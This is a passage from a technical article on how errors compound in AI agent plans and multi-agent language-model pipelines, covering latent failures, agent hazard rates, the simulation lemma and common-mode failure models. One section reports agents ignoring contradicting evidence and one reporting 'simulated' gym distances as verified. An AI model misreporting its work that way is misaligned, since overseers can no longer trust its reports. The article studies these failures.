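| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 82 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 36 |
| InternVL3.5 30B A3B | 79 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 62 | 96 | 92 | 93 | 100 | 0 |

InternVL3.5 38B and InternVL3.5 30B A3B both answered at least 97% of all questions correctly, but the 38B model solved 88% of the tasks and the 30B model solved 4%. They differed mainly on `clear`, the precondition for every move. Perfect answers about left and right raise a model's overall accuracy without helping the plan. However, accuracy on `clear` is only loosely related to task success. The 8B model was only three points better on `clear` than the 30B model but solved nine times as many tasks, and with 25 tasks per model, some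 of that difference may be luck.

The household facts were harder to judge. Even the strongest models got fewer than 90% of the answers right for `nextto`, `open` and `reachable`, though they did better on more clear-cut facts such as `holding` and `inside`. Whether an object is within reach is partly a matter of interpretation, and the preconditions of all seven household actions use `reachable`. A single task can require up to 120 answers. On the 25 hardest household tasks, GPT-5.2 answered 82% of the questions correctly but solved none of the tasks.

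Merler and colleagues also read through failed attempts and found two ways a misjudged precondition could cause the failure. In one Blocksworld task, the plan had to move an orange block from the top of its column, but the model answered that the block wasn't on top. The planner therefore treated the block as stuck, and the attempt failed because no other sequence of moves reached the goal.

In a household task, the goal was to have two windows open, and one already was. The model answered that this window was closed, so the planner generated an action to open it, which the simulator rejected. Because the picture hadn't changed, checking it again was likely to produce the same answer and plan, and the robot could repeat the rejected action indefinitely. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which removes random variation from the output and makes a repeated answer even more likely.

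One version of the system was designed to break this loop. After a rejected action, it showed the model its earlier answers with a warning that one or more were very likely wrong. Success stayed at 47% in Blocksworld and rose only from 4% to 5% in the household.

### Plans that run to the end and still fail

A missing precondition causes a visible failure only if the world enforces it. The simulator rejected the attempt to open a window that was already open. Similarly, a robot can't put down an object it isn't holding, so if a rule omits that condition, the attempt fails immediately. But nothing stops the hospital robot from carrying medicine with its cooler off. The cooler affects only the state of the medicine on arrival, so every step of the delivery still succeeds.

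In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call such cases latent failures, a safety engineering term for errors that have no effect until they combine with something else. They studied these failures in kitchen plans written by language models. In their main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. The salad is unsafe to eat even though every action succeeded.

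To detect this, Lu and colleagues built a model of a kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, taken from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables. Each action has preconditions and effects, as in PDDL. GPT-5.4 drafted most of the definitions and the researchers corrected them. A program then checks a plan step by step and records an immediate failure whenever a precondition doesn't hold. It also tracks contamination, which spreads from raw meat to the board and from the board to the next food. At the end, it looks for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on.

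Six models each wrote plans for 100 dishes, averaging about 27 actions per dish. No model wrote more than 17 plans without a failure. The share of plans with a latent failure ranged from 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 56% for GPT-5.4. Some latent failures, such as a stove left on, can still be corrected, but between 20% and 45% of plans, depending on the model, contained one that no later action could undo, such as contaminated salad.

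The 56% figure overstates how many plans would run to the end and fail silently. The checking program keeps running after a broken precondition, so it also counts latent failures in plans that would have stopped earlier. Subtracting the plans with an immediate failure from those with any failure leaves the plans whose only failures are latent, which for GPT-5.4 is 13 out of 100.

Lu and colleagues then tried a prompt that tells the model to simulate the consequences of each step before writing it down. The model has to work out what the step would change, check its preconditions, look for hazards and revise the step if it finds a problem. The table compares the results with those from the ordinary prompt for three of the models, as numbers of plans out of 100.

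| Model | Prompt | No failure | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Latent failure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 13 | 74 | 56 | 13 |
| | Simulation | 54 | 38 | 17 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary | 11 | 85 | 29 | 4 |
| | Simulation | 52 | 35 | 20 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ordinary | 17 | 66 | 32 | 17 |
| | Simulation | 24 | 75 | 24 | 1 |

Latent failures per plan fell by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the number of Claude's plans that would run to the end with a latent failure rose from 4 to 13, because the prompt removed many of the immediate failures that would have stopped those plans and left some of the latent ones.

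The 72% is probably an overestimate of the prompt's effect. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers also increased the amount of reasoning the model did before answering. The other four models kept their settings, and their latent failures fell by 16% to 26%. Those models are also weaker, so it is hard to tell whether the extra reasoning or the strength of the model explains the difference. A simpler method, in which the model reviews its finished plan against a checklist, left Claude with slightly fewer latent failures than simulation did (0.26 per plan versus 0.30).

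Feedback from the kitchen didn't reduce latent failures either. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with ReAct, which gives the model the result of each action before it chooses the next. Immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback covers broken preconditions but not dirty boards, and the extra actions the model takes after each correction create more chances for contamination. The LLM+P pipeline failed at the planner stage on all 100 dishes.

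Lu and colleagues also split the simulation prompt into two parts and tested each on GPT-5.4. The instructions to track the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at 1.13. The instructions to check for hazards cut latent failures to 0.55. They name specific dangers, such as using one board for raw meat and vegetables, so they supply some of the rules the model had been leaving out. Similarly, the hospital's planner can track perfectly whether the cooler is on, but it will still leave the cooler off until someone puts `(cooler-on)` back into the rule.

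## How do errors grow over many steps and hand-offs?

A single wrong step can ruin a plan, and a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong. In the simplest model of this, every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the plan needs all N of them:

P(success) = pᴺ.

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, a 10-step plan succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step plan 37% of the time. The probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps. If only one step in a thousand fails, it falls below one half at 693 steps, so cutting the failure rate to a tenth allows plans about ten times as long. Researchers have used voting at each step to get a language model through a task of more than a million steps.

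The formula makes three assumptions:

- **No recovery.** One failed step ends the attempt. If a system instead notices and repairs nine out of ten failed steps, a 1% failure rate acts like 0.1%, and the halfway point moves from 69 steps to 693.
- **Equal steps.** Ten steps at 99% succeed together about 90% of the time, and so do nine perfect steps and one at 90%. But in the uneven plan, only work on the weak step can improve the result.
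- **Independence.** One step's failure says nothing about the others.

Independence matters most in distinguishing random faults from common-mode failures, which share a single cause. Suppose the hospital robot makes 20 deliveries a day and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the robot has no failures on 82% of days. Now suppose instead that on one day in a hundred, a misleading template corrupts the whole list of doors and all 20 deliveries fail, and that none fail on other days. Each delivery still has a 1% chance of failing, but the robot now has no failures on 99% of days.

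When failures share a cause, a long run has a higher chance of success than pᴺ. But a second attempt, which would cut independent failures from 1% to 0.01%, doesn't help on a day when a bad template causes the failures.

### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

The hazard rate is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. In the pᴺ model, it is 1 − p at every step. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that AI agents also have a roughly constant hazard rate. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by taking actions and reading the results. The data came from METR, a research organisation that gives agents software and research tasks and measures each task's length by how long a human needs to complete it.

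Ord's model has an agent fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves whenever the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life h:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Under Ord's formula, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks. The formula predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated 15 minutes for that success rate, which Ord considers within the margin of error. He suggests that success falls this way because long tasks contain many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

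Humans didn't fit this pattern of a constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%, which makes the mismatch much larger.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis used a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

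S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was 0.37.

The choice of curve matters little near 50% success but a lot at high reliability. If the hazard is constant, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time on 52-second tasks. Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, that length falls to about three seconds. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better and gives a 99% length about 20 times longer than the Weibull's. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right and that the lengths agents can handle at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain.

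### Easy and hard tasks

A hazard may also only appear to fall. Suppose half the robot's errands of each length are on quiet floors, where it has a constant 1% chance of failing each minute, and the other half are on busy floors, where it has a constant 10% chance.

| Length of errand | Success on quiet floors | Success on busy floors | Average success | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
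| 10 minutes | 90% | 35% | 63% | 37% (from 100%) |
| 20 minutes | 82% | 12% | 47% | 25% |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 4% | 39% | 17% |
| 40 minutes | 67% | 1% | 34% | 13% |

The last column gives each drop as a share of the previous average. Almost all of the long errands that succeed are on quiet floors, so the averages alone make it look as if the robot becomes safer as an errand goes on.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved a stronger version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If METR's curve is shallow enough, a mixture of tasks can produce it exactly, whether the hazard within every task stays constant or rises. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between the three explanations, because they all predict the same curve.

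Running each task twice helps show whether errands of the same length differ in difficulty. On the 20-minute errands, both runs succeed with probability 0.82² on quiet floors and 0.12² on busy ones, which averages 34%. If all 20-minute errands were equally hard, each with a 47% chance of success, both runs would succeed only 22% of the time.

Zhao turns this into a general test. Let z be the difficulty of a task, so that one run succeeds with probability exp(−z(t/s)ᵏ). Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that:

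exp(−2z(t/s)ᵏ) = exp(−z(2^(1/k) t/s)ᵏ).

The right-hand side is the probability that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This remains true after averaging over difficulties, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. With a constant hazard, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. This matches the table, where 34% is also the single-run average at 40 minutes. If the task with the matching single-run success rate is more than twice as long, the hazard falls; if it is less than twice as long, the hazard rises.

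Zhao applied the test to two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models. The results from the newer release were less clear, with estimates pointing to a rising hazard for three of the five strong models with enough suitable runs, but for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks that humans had completed while being timed.

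The test also assumes that runs of the same task fail independently, given the task's difficulty. If an outage makes several runs fail together, their outcomes agree more often than those of independent runs would, which biases the result towards a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also compared runs started in different batches, at least an hour apart. This removes the effect of causes confined to one batch, but not of causes shared by all batches.

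METR also never observed one task at several lengths, so no analysis of these data can determine whether an apparent rise in hazard comes from agents accumulating errors or from long tasks being harder per minute than human working time suggests. Zhao recommends cutting the same task off at several points and running each version repeatedly.

### Planning with a slightly wrong model

A planner's description can also be slightly wrong everywhere. It might assign a 1% chance to a delay that happens 2% of the time. The simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with learned models, limits how much such errors can distort the planner's estimate of the value of a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state.

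Suppose the robot acts for H steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each one. The policy's value is its expected total reward, so it lies between 0 and H. The planner knows the rewards, but it has a model P̂ of what each action leads to instead of the true probabilities P. The total-variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

TV(P, P̂) = ½ Σ |P(s′) − P̂(s′)|.

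If this distance is at most e for every state and action, the planner misjudges the value of a fixed policy by at most

eH(H − 1)/2.

To derive the bound, let Vₕ(s) be the true value from state s with h steps left, V̂ₕ(s) the planner's estimate, and Dₕ the largest gap between them in any state. With one step left, only the known reward matters, so D₁ = 0. With more steps left, the reward for the current step cancels and the gap splits into two sums:

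Vₕ(s) − V̂ₕ(s) = Σ P(s′)[Vₕ₋₁(s′) − V̂ₕ₋₁(s′)] + Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V̂ₕ₋₁(s′).

The first sum is an average of gaps with h − 1 steps left, so it can't exceed Dₕ₋₁. The second comes from the model's error about the current step. The remaining value is between 0 and h − 1, so an error of e in the probabilities can change its average by at most e(h − 1). Therefore

Dₕ ≤ Dₕ₋₁ + e(h − 1),

and adding up the steps gives e(1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = eH(H − 1)/2.

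With e = 0.01 and H = 20, the bound is 1.9 out of a possible 20. With H = 40, it is 7.8 out of 40, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the possible error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the bound for endless tasks with discounted future rewards, where the error also grows with the square of the effective horizon.

When errors are small, the bound is close to the worst possible error. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step but has a 1% chance of breaking down for good after each step, and the planner's model leaves out breakdowns. The planner predicts a total of 20, but the true expected value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹, or about 18.2, so the prediction is wrong by 1.8. This is the pᴺ model again, with a reward for every step completed before the failure. For large errors the bound becomes loose. With e = 0.5, it allows an error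 of 95, although the total reward can't exceed 20. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) replaces the bound with an exact worst-case limit and shows that the usual form is the best straight-line approximation to that limit when errors are small.

A planner also chooses among policies, which can double the loss. It may overrate the policy it picks by 1.9 and underrate the best one by 1.9, so its choice could be up to 3.8 worse than the best.

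Real losses may be far smaller than this. The derivation uses the largest error in any state, even one the robot never enters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that instead averages the error over the states the policy visits in the model. The derivation also assumes that each wrong prediction confuses the best possible future with the worst. If the model puts the robot on the left side of the corridor when it is on the right, the medicine still arrives at the same time. Errors can also cancel. In the proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the total gap is a sum of one-step errors along the path, and some of these can be positive and others negative.

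These reasons offer little reassurance about the false line `(open door-4)`, which makes an impossible move certain rather than changing a probability by 1%. That means e = 1, and the bound of 190 out of 20 is useless. Averaging over visited states doesn't help either, because the planner sends the robot to door 4. The survey's second version of the lemma accounts for this problem with an extra term that measures how far the chosen policy departs from the one that collected the data for the model.

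### A wrong number in a chain of agents

An error can also change form when one language model passes text to another. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a Writer turns the results into prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's text.

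The experimenters altered 346 numbers in the Researcher's output, across 140 questions. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In one example, a company's cost of goods changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The Analyst then uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the analysis.

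Singh and Pawar model an error's path through the hand-offs as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. The error can be in one of four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative or invisible. To measure the transitions, they used a program at each hand-off to compare numbers in the text with reference values. The share of altered numbers the program missed, which they call the escape probability, rose from 24.6% at the first hand-off to 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third.

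They conclude that a developer should put the first check directly after the Researcher, where the program can compare raw numbers. With checks at all three hand-offs, 16.2% of the altered numbers survived in the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 60.7% with no checks.

Much of the rise in escape probability comes from how it was calculated. Each percentage is a share of all 346 altered numbers, including those that had already disappeared from the text. The table also gives an approximate catch rate for the numbers still in the text, assuming that every number caught was still there.

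| Hand-off | Escape probability | Altered numbers still in the text | Caught, of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 24.6% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst to Writer | 48.3% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 89.3% | 24.6% | 43% |

The last check is still the weakest, but it misses a little over half of the errors that reach it, rather than nine-tenths. "Invisible" is too strong a name for the final state, because in a separate test without intermediate checks, a similar program still found 67.1% of the altered numbers in the Reviewer's output. Some of the others had probably been left out of the 300-to-500-word report, although a ratio calculated from a missing number could still appear in it.

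The comparison with the end check isn't fair either. The checks between agents passed corrections to the next agent, but the end check could only report errors because no agent came after it. It therefore had almost no way to lower the survival rate. A better test would send the finished report back for correction and then count the remaining errors.

The most useful result on shared failures is that Singh and Pawar's model underestimates how many errors escape all three checks, which they treat as a minor discrepancy. The model multiplies the escape probabilities, 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, and predicts that 10.6% of errors will escape, but 23.1% did. The first check missed 85 of the 346 altered numbers, and the other two together caught only about five of those. They would have caught nearly 50 if the checks' misses had been independent. Singh and Pawar attribute the excess to rounding and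 changes of format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". A program that can't match a number in one format will probably miss it at the next hand-off too.

Checking early is still sensible. In the hospital, somebody can compare `(open door-4)` directly with the notice on door 4. Once the planner has turned the list into an arrival time of 10:15, they first have to work out which doors that time depends on.

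### When later agents can see the original request

Errors don't always grow along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade* by Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), each agent received the original prompt and everything the previous agents had written. The researchers ran 500 chains on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, without planting errors in the main experiment. They split each answer into single claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported each one, combining text similarity with a language model's judgment.

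In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. The researchers model each score as depending on the one before:

hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + βH(p) + noise,

where H(p) stands for the uncertainty in the prompt itself. If α is between 0 and 1, earlier errors fade, but the score settles at βH(p)/(1 − α), not at zero. More agents can't remove errors that come from an unclear request.

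The improvement may be partly an artefact of the score. The researchers measured factual accuracy separately, and it fell from 0.789 to 0.769. If later agents had mainly corrected false claims, accuracy should have risen. They may instead have made claims vaguer or dropped details.

### Where failed runs went wrong

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied where mistakes arise naturally, rather than what happens after one is planted at a known place. They traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure. Most of the runs came from a public collection called Who&When, and in those the mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through.

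Agents reused the false belief a median of five times between that origin and the visible failure. The most common origins were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42% of runs) and invented facts or results (26%).

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

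Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and the system responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false belief. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem came back.

These figures cover only failed runs. They leave out runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered, so they don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. The labelling is also a weakness, because Claude labelled every run and the researchers report no comparison with human annotators using the same instructions. For 88 runs, they did compare the step Claude marked as the error's origin with existing human labels, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. However, the human labels marked the decisive mistake, which isn't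 always the first.

Some failures came from a content filter rather than from an agent's beliefs. In 26 of 58 runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human labelers blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs. Counting failures by agent would make several agents look unreliable when the failures shared one cause.

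### Repaired, passed on or shared?

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) records the answer at every stage of a chain of three language-model roles, so repairs are visible. A Planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an Executor solves the question with that proposal in view, and a Critic reviews the result. Unlike the hospital's planner, this Planner doesn't search for action sequences.

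The first model made the most difference. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, its proposal was wrong 7% of the time when it was Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% when it was Claude Sonnet and 40% when it was GPT-4o. Claude was the most active at repair, and as Executor it corrected a wrong proposal in 10% of cases and made a right one wrong in 0.25%. These two percentages seem to be shares of all questions, not just those with a wrong proposal, so they don't give the chance that an error gets repaired.

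Comparing the proposals with the final answers gives a better idea of how errors change along a chain. GPT-4o went first in two of the chains. It also played the other two roles in one of them, while Claude was the Executor and Gemini the Critic in the other. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Questions | GPT-4o's proposals | Final answers, GPT-4o in every role | Final answers, Claude then Gemini | Gemini alone |
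|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (exams) | 40.5 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| PythonIO (programming) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 28.6 | 28.6 | 19.4 | 15.5 |

On the exam questions, GPT-4o repaired many of its own errors. On the other two sets, two more passes by the same model made no overall difference. Claude and Gemini did much better, but Gemini alone did at least as well on all three sets, so this doesn't prove that a mixture of models repairs errors well. On the logic questions, Gemini was right less often at the end of the chain than on its own, perhaps because a wrong proposal sometimes misled it.

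Barrak also credits structured hand-offs with large gains over a simple chain. With Claude in every role, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61% to 98%. But Claude's first proposals in the structured version were already about 96% right, before any hand-off. Most of that gain must come from something other than the hand-offs, such as a better prompt for the first stage.

The rule for assigning blame has a similar problem. If all three models answer a question wrongly, the rule attributes the error to the Planner, on the assumption that it passed down the chain. But the question itself may have misled each model, so the Executor would have been wrong even without seeing the proposal. The stored answers look the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to ask the Executor and the Critic the same questions again without showing them the earlier answers.

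## How are independent and shared failures modelled?

The hospital's list of open doors can contain two kinds of shared error. One model may misread several notices for the same reason, or several models may misread the same notice. These two kinds of error have opposite effects on the robot's plan.

Suppose again that all ten doors are closed, a model reports each one as open with probability 5%, and one false line spoils the plan. The hospital could instead give the notices to three models, here called readers, and list a door as open only when at least two readers report it as open.

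If every error is independent, the vote gets a given door wrong with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

Over ten doors, the chance of at least one false line is then 1 − 0.99275¹⁰, or 7.0%, compared with 40.1% for one reader. The table also includes cases with shared errors. If errors are shared across doors, a single misreading flips all ten, and if they are shared across readers, all three make exactly the same mistakes.

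| Errors across doors | Errors across readers | Plan fails, one reader | Plan fails, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 40.1% | 7.0% |
| Independent | Shared | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Shared | Independent | 5% | 0.7% |
| Shared | Shared | 5% | 5% |

In every row, each reader is right about 95% of doors. As with the robot's 20 daily deliveries, dependence between errors on different doors helps a plan that needs all ten statements to be right, but it would hurt a plan that needs only one to be right. If all ten doors were open, a reader that misreads the whole list at once would report all ten as closed on 5% of days, while a reader with independent errors would almost never do so.

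Dependence between readers defeats the vote whether or not the doors fail together.

The result also depends on what the readers vote on. If the hospital ran the planner once for each reader and took a vote on the finished plans, the corridor would win a majority on only 65% of days, because even with fully independent errors each reader's plan is wrong on 40.1% of days. Voting door by door works much better because two readers rarely make a mistake about the same door.

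Real errors usually fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared, and reliability engineers have several ways of describing the middle.

### Some inputs are harder than others

In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers tried having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, a method called N-version programming. They hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that even if the teams never communicate, their programs will fail together more often than they would if failures were independent, when some inputs are harder than others.

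Their model uses a difficulty function θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. In the hospital, x is a notice and a version is a reader. For any particular notice, two readers chosen independently both fail with probability θ(x)². But the notices vary, so the overall probability is an average over the notices that the hospital receives:

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

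The last step follows from the definition of variance. The squared mean is the answer under independence, and the variance is the extra risk, which is zero only if all the notices are equally difficult.

Suppose that 90% of notices have a difficulty of 0.01 and the other 10%, with some confusing phrase in them, have a difficulty of 0.41. The mean is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05,

so each reader still has a 5% error rate. The probability that two readers both fail is

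0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169,

compared with 0.0025 under independence. Once one reader has made a mistake, the chance that another makes it too rises from 5% to 34%, because the notice is probably one of the confusing ones.

A majority vote of three readers is wrong on a notice with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This is 0.03% for the easy notices and 37% for the hard ones, or about 3.7% overall. Voting therefore lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.7%, whereas independent errors would have lowered it to 0.7%. Even with 21 readers, the rate would still be 2.0%.

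Adding readers helps in this example because no notice misleads more than half of them. If one notice in twelve misled 60% of readers and the others misled nobody, the average error rate would still be 5%, but a majority vote of three readers would be wrong 5.4% of the time. As more readers were added, that figure would approach 8.3%, because the majority would be wrong about every confusing notice. Eckhardt and Lee give a milder case in which the system works best with seven versions. Adding more makes it worse, though still better than a single version.

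Variation between inputs doesn't have to be large to increase the number of versions needed. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but under the model it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee chose these numbers for illustration because they had almost no data on real programs.

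Data came a year later from an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. They firmly rejected the assumption that the versions failed independently (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). Systems of three versions that voted on the output were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions, although some trios were less reliable than some single programs. More recently, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that independence also fails for programs written by AI agents, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) sets out a way to test for independence across twelve models.

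The difficulty function describes an average over all the versions someone might have written, so it can't predict how three particular versions will behave. Estimating it directly takes many versions. The formula also relies on the versions being drawn independently. Two readers fine-tuned from the same base model aren't drawn independently, so they may fail together even more often than the formula predicts.

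Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, attributes a similar model for hardware to Hughes. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too. A pump may fail today and start tomorrow under the same conditions, whereas Eckhardt and Lee assumed that a program that fails on an input always fails on it. Language models are often more like the pump, because their output can vary between runs on the same input. The same formula then works for one model run several times, with θ(x) as that model's chance of misreading notice x.

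Errors can also be correlated across notices if some readers are weaker than others. A mistake on one notice then suggests a weak reader, which will probably make more mistakes on the rest. Suppose the hospital picks its reader at random, and half the available readers have a 1% error rate and half have 9%. The average error rate is still 5%, but the robot's plan now fails on 35% of days instead of 40%. As in the table, dependence between facts concentrates the errors on fewer days.

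### Deliberately different methods

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions produced by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two fail together less often than independent versions would.

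For example, reader A could work from the notices and reader B from photographs of the doors. A has a 41% error rate on the 10% of doors with confusing notices and 1% on the rest. B has a 41% error rate on a different 10% of doors, which are badly lit, and 1% on the rest. Each is wrong 5% of the time, but both are wrong about the same door with probability

0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.41 × 0.01 = 0.0009.

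That is 0.09%, compared with 0.25% for independent readers and 1.69% for two readers of the notices. This would be the rate of false lines if the hospital listed a door as open only when both readers agreed. The hospital would also leave out more doors that are open, but that usually only makes the robot's route longer.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson data. The correlation was negative in another experiment's data, where researchers had planted the errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived. A smaller positive covariance is still an improvement, unless the second method is inaccurate enough to cancel the gain.

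Using different methods doesn't always improve a majority vote, however. Suppose that handwritten, faded and bilingual notices each make up 2.5% of the total. Reader A always misreads the handwritten and faded ones, B the faded and bilingual ones, and C the handwritten and bilingual ones. Each reader is wrong 5% of the time, but two of the three readers misread every one of these notices, so the vote is wrong 7.5% of the time. Three copies of reader A would be wrong only 5% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues mention that such cases exist for two-out-of-three systems.

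### The beta factor

Engineers rarely have enough data to estimate a difficulty function. The beta-factor model replaces it with one number, the fraction β of a component's failures that come from a cause shared by all the copies. The model assumes that a shared cause makes every copy fail and that all other failures are independent.

For readers with an error rate p, the shared part is βp. The independent part q is what remains:

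q = (p − βp)/(1 − βp).

A majority of three is wrong if the shared cause occurs, or if it doesn't and at least two readers fail independently:

P(vote fails) = βp + (1 − βp)(3q² − 2q³).

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the shared part is 0.015 and q is about 0.036. The vote fails with probability 0.015 + 0.0036, or about 1.9%. Adding more readers can remove only the 0.0036, so the error rate never falls below 1.5%.

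Littlewood reports values of β between 0.07 and 0.4 from a study of hardware. He also cites that study's example of a two-out-of-three system that must fail less than once in a thousand demands. Each component could fail 18 times in a thousand demands if failures were independent, but only about five times with realistic common-mode failures.

Littlewood questions whether β stays constant as components improve, since a change that removes independent errors may leave the shared ones in place. If a better model lowered the readers' error rate from 5% to 2% but kept the same shared 1.5%, β would rise from 0.3 to 0.75. Each reader would make far fewer errors, but a vote between them would lose most of its benefit. Littlewood found little hard evidence on how β changes in practice.

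The model also cannot represent a cause that misleads only two of the three readers. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, lists several alternatives, including the binomial failure rate model, in which each component has some probability of failing when a shock occurs, so one, several or all of them may fail. The confusing notices with a difficulty of 0.41 act much like such a shock.

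### One hidden factor

A single-factor copula lets the shared influence vary in strength. A copula is a way of joining separate probabilities, here each reader's error rate, into one joint distribution. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use one for language models. In its simplest form, each reader j gets a hidden score for each notice:

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j.

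U and ξ_j are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. All the readers share U, which can stand for how clear the notice is, while ξ_j is specific to reader j. A reader makes a mistake when its score falls below a threshold set to match its error rate. For a 5% error rate, the threshold is −1.645. The latent correlation ρ determines how strongly U affects the scores. At ρ = 0 the readers fail independently, and at ρ = 1 readers with the same error rate always fail together.

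For readers with the same error rate, this is Eckhardt and Lee's model with a smooth range of difficulties, one for each value of U. It also shows what happens with an unlimited number of readers. The majority is wrong whenever U is low enough to mislead more than half of them, which happens with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

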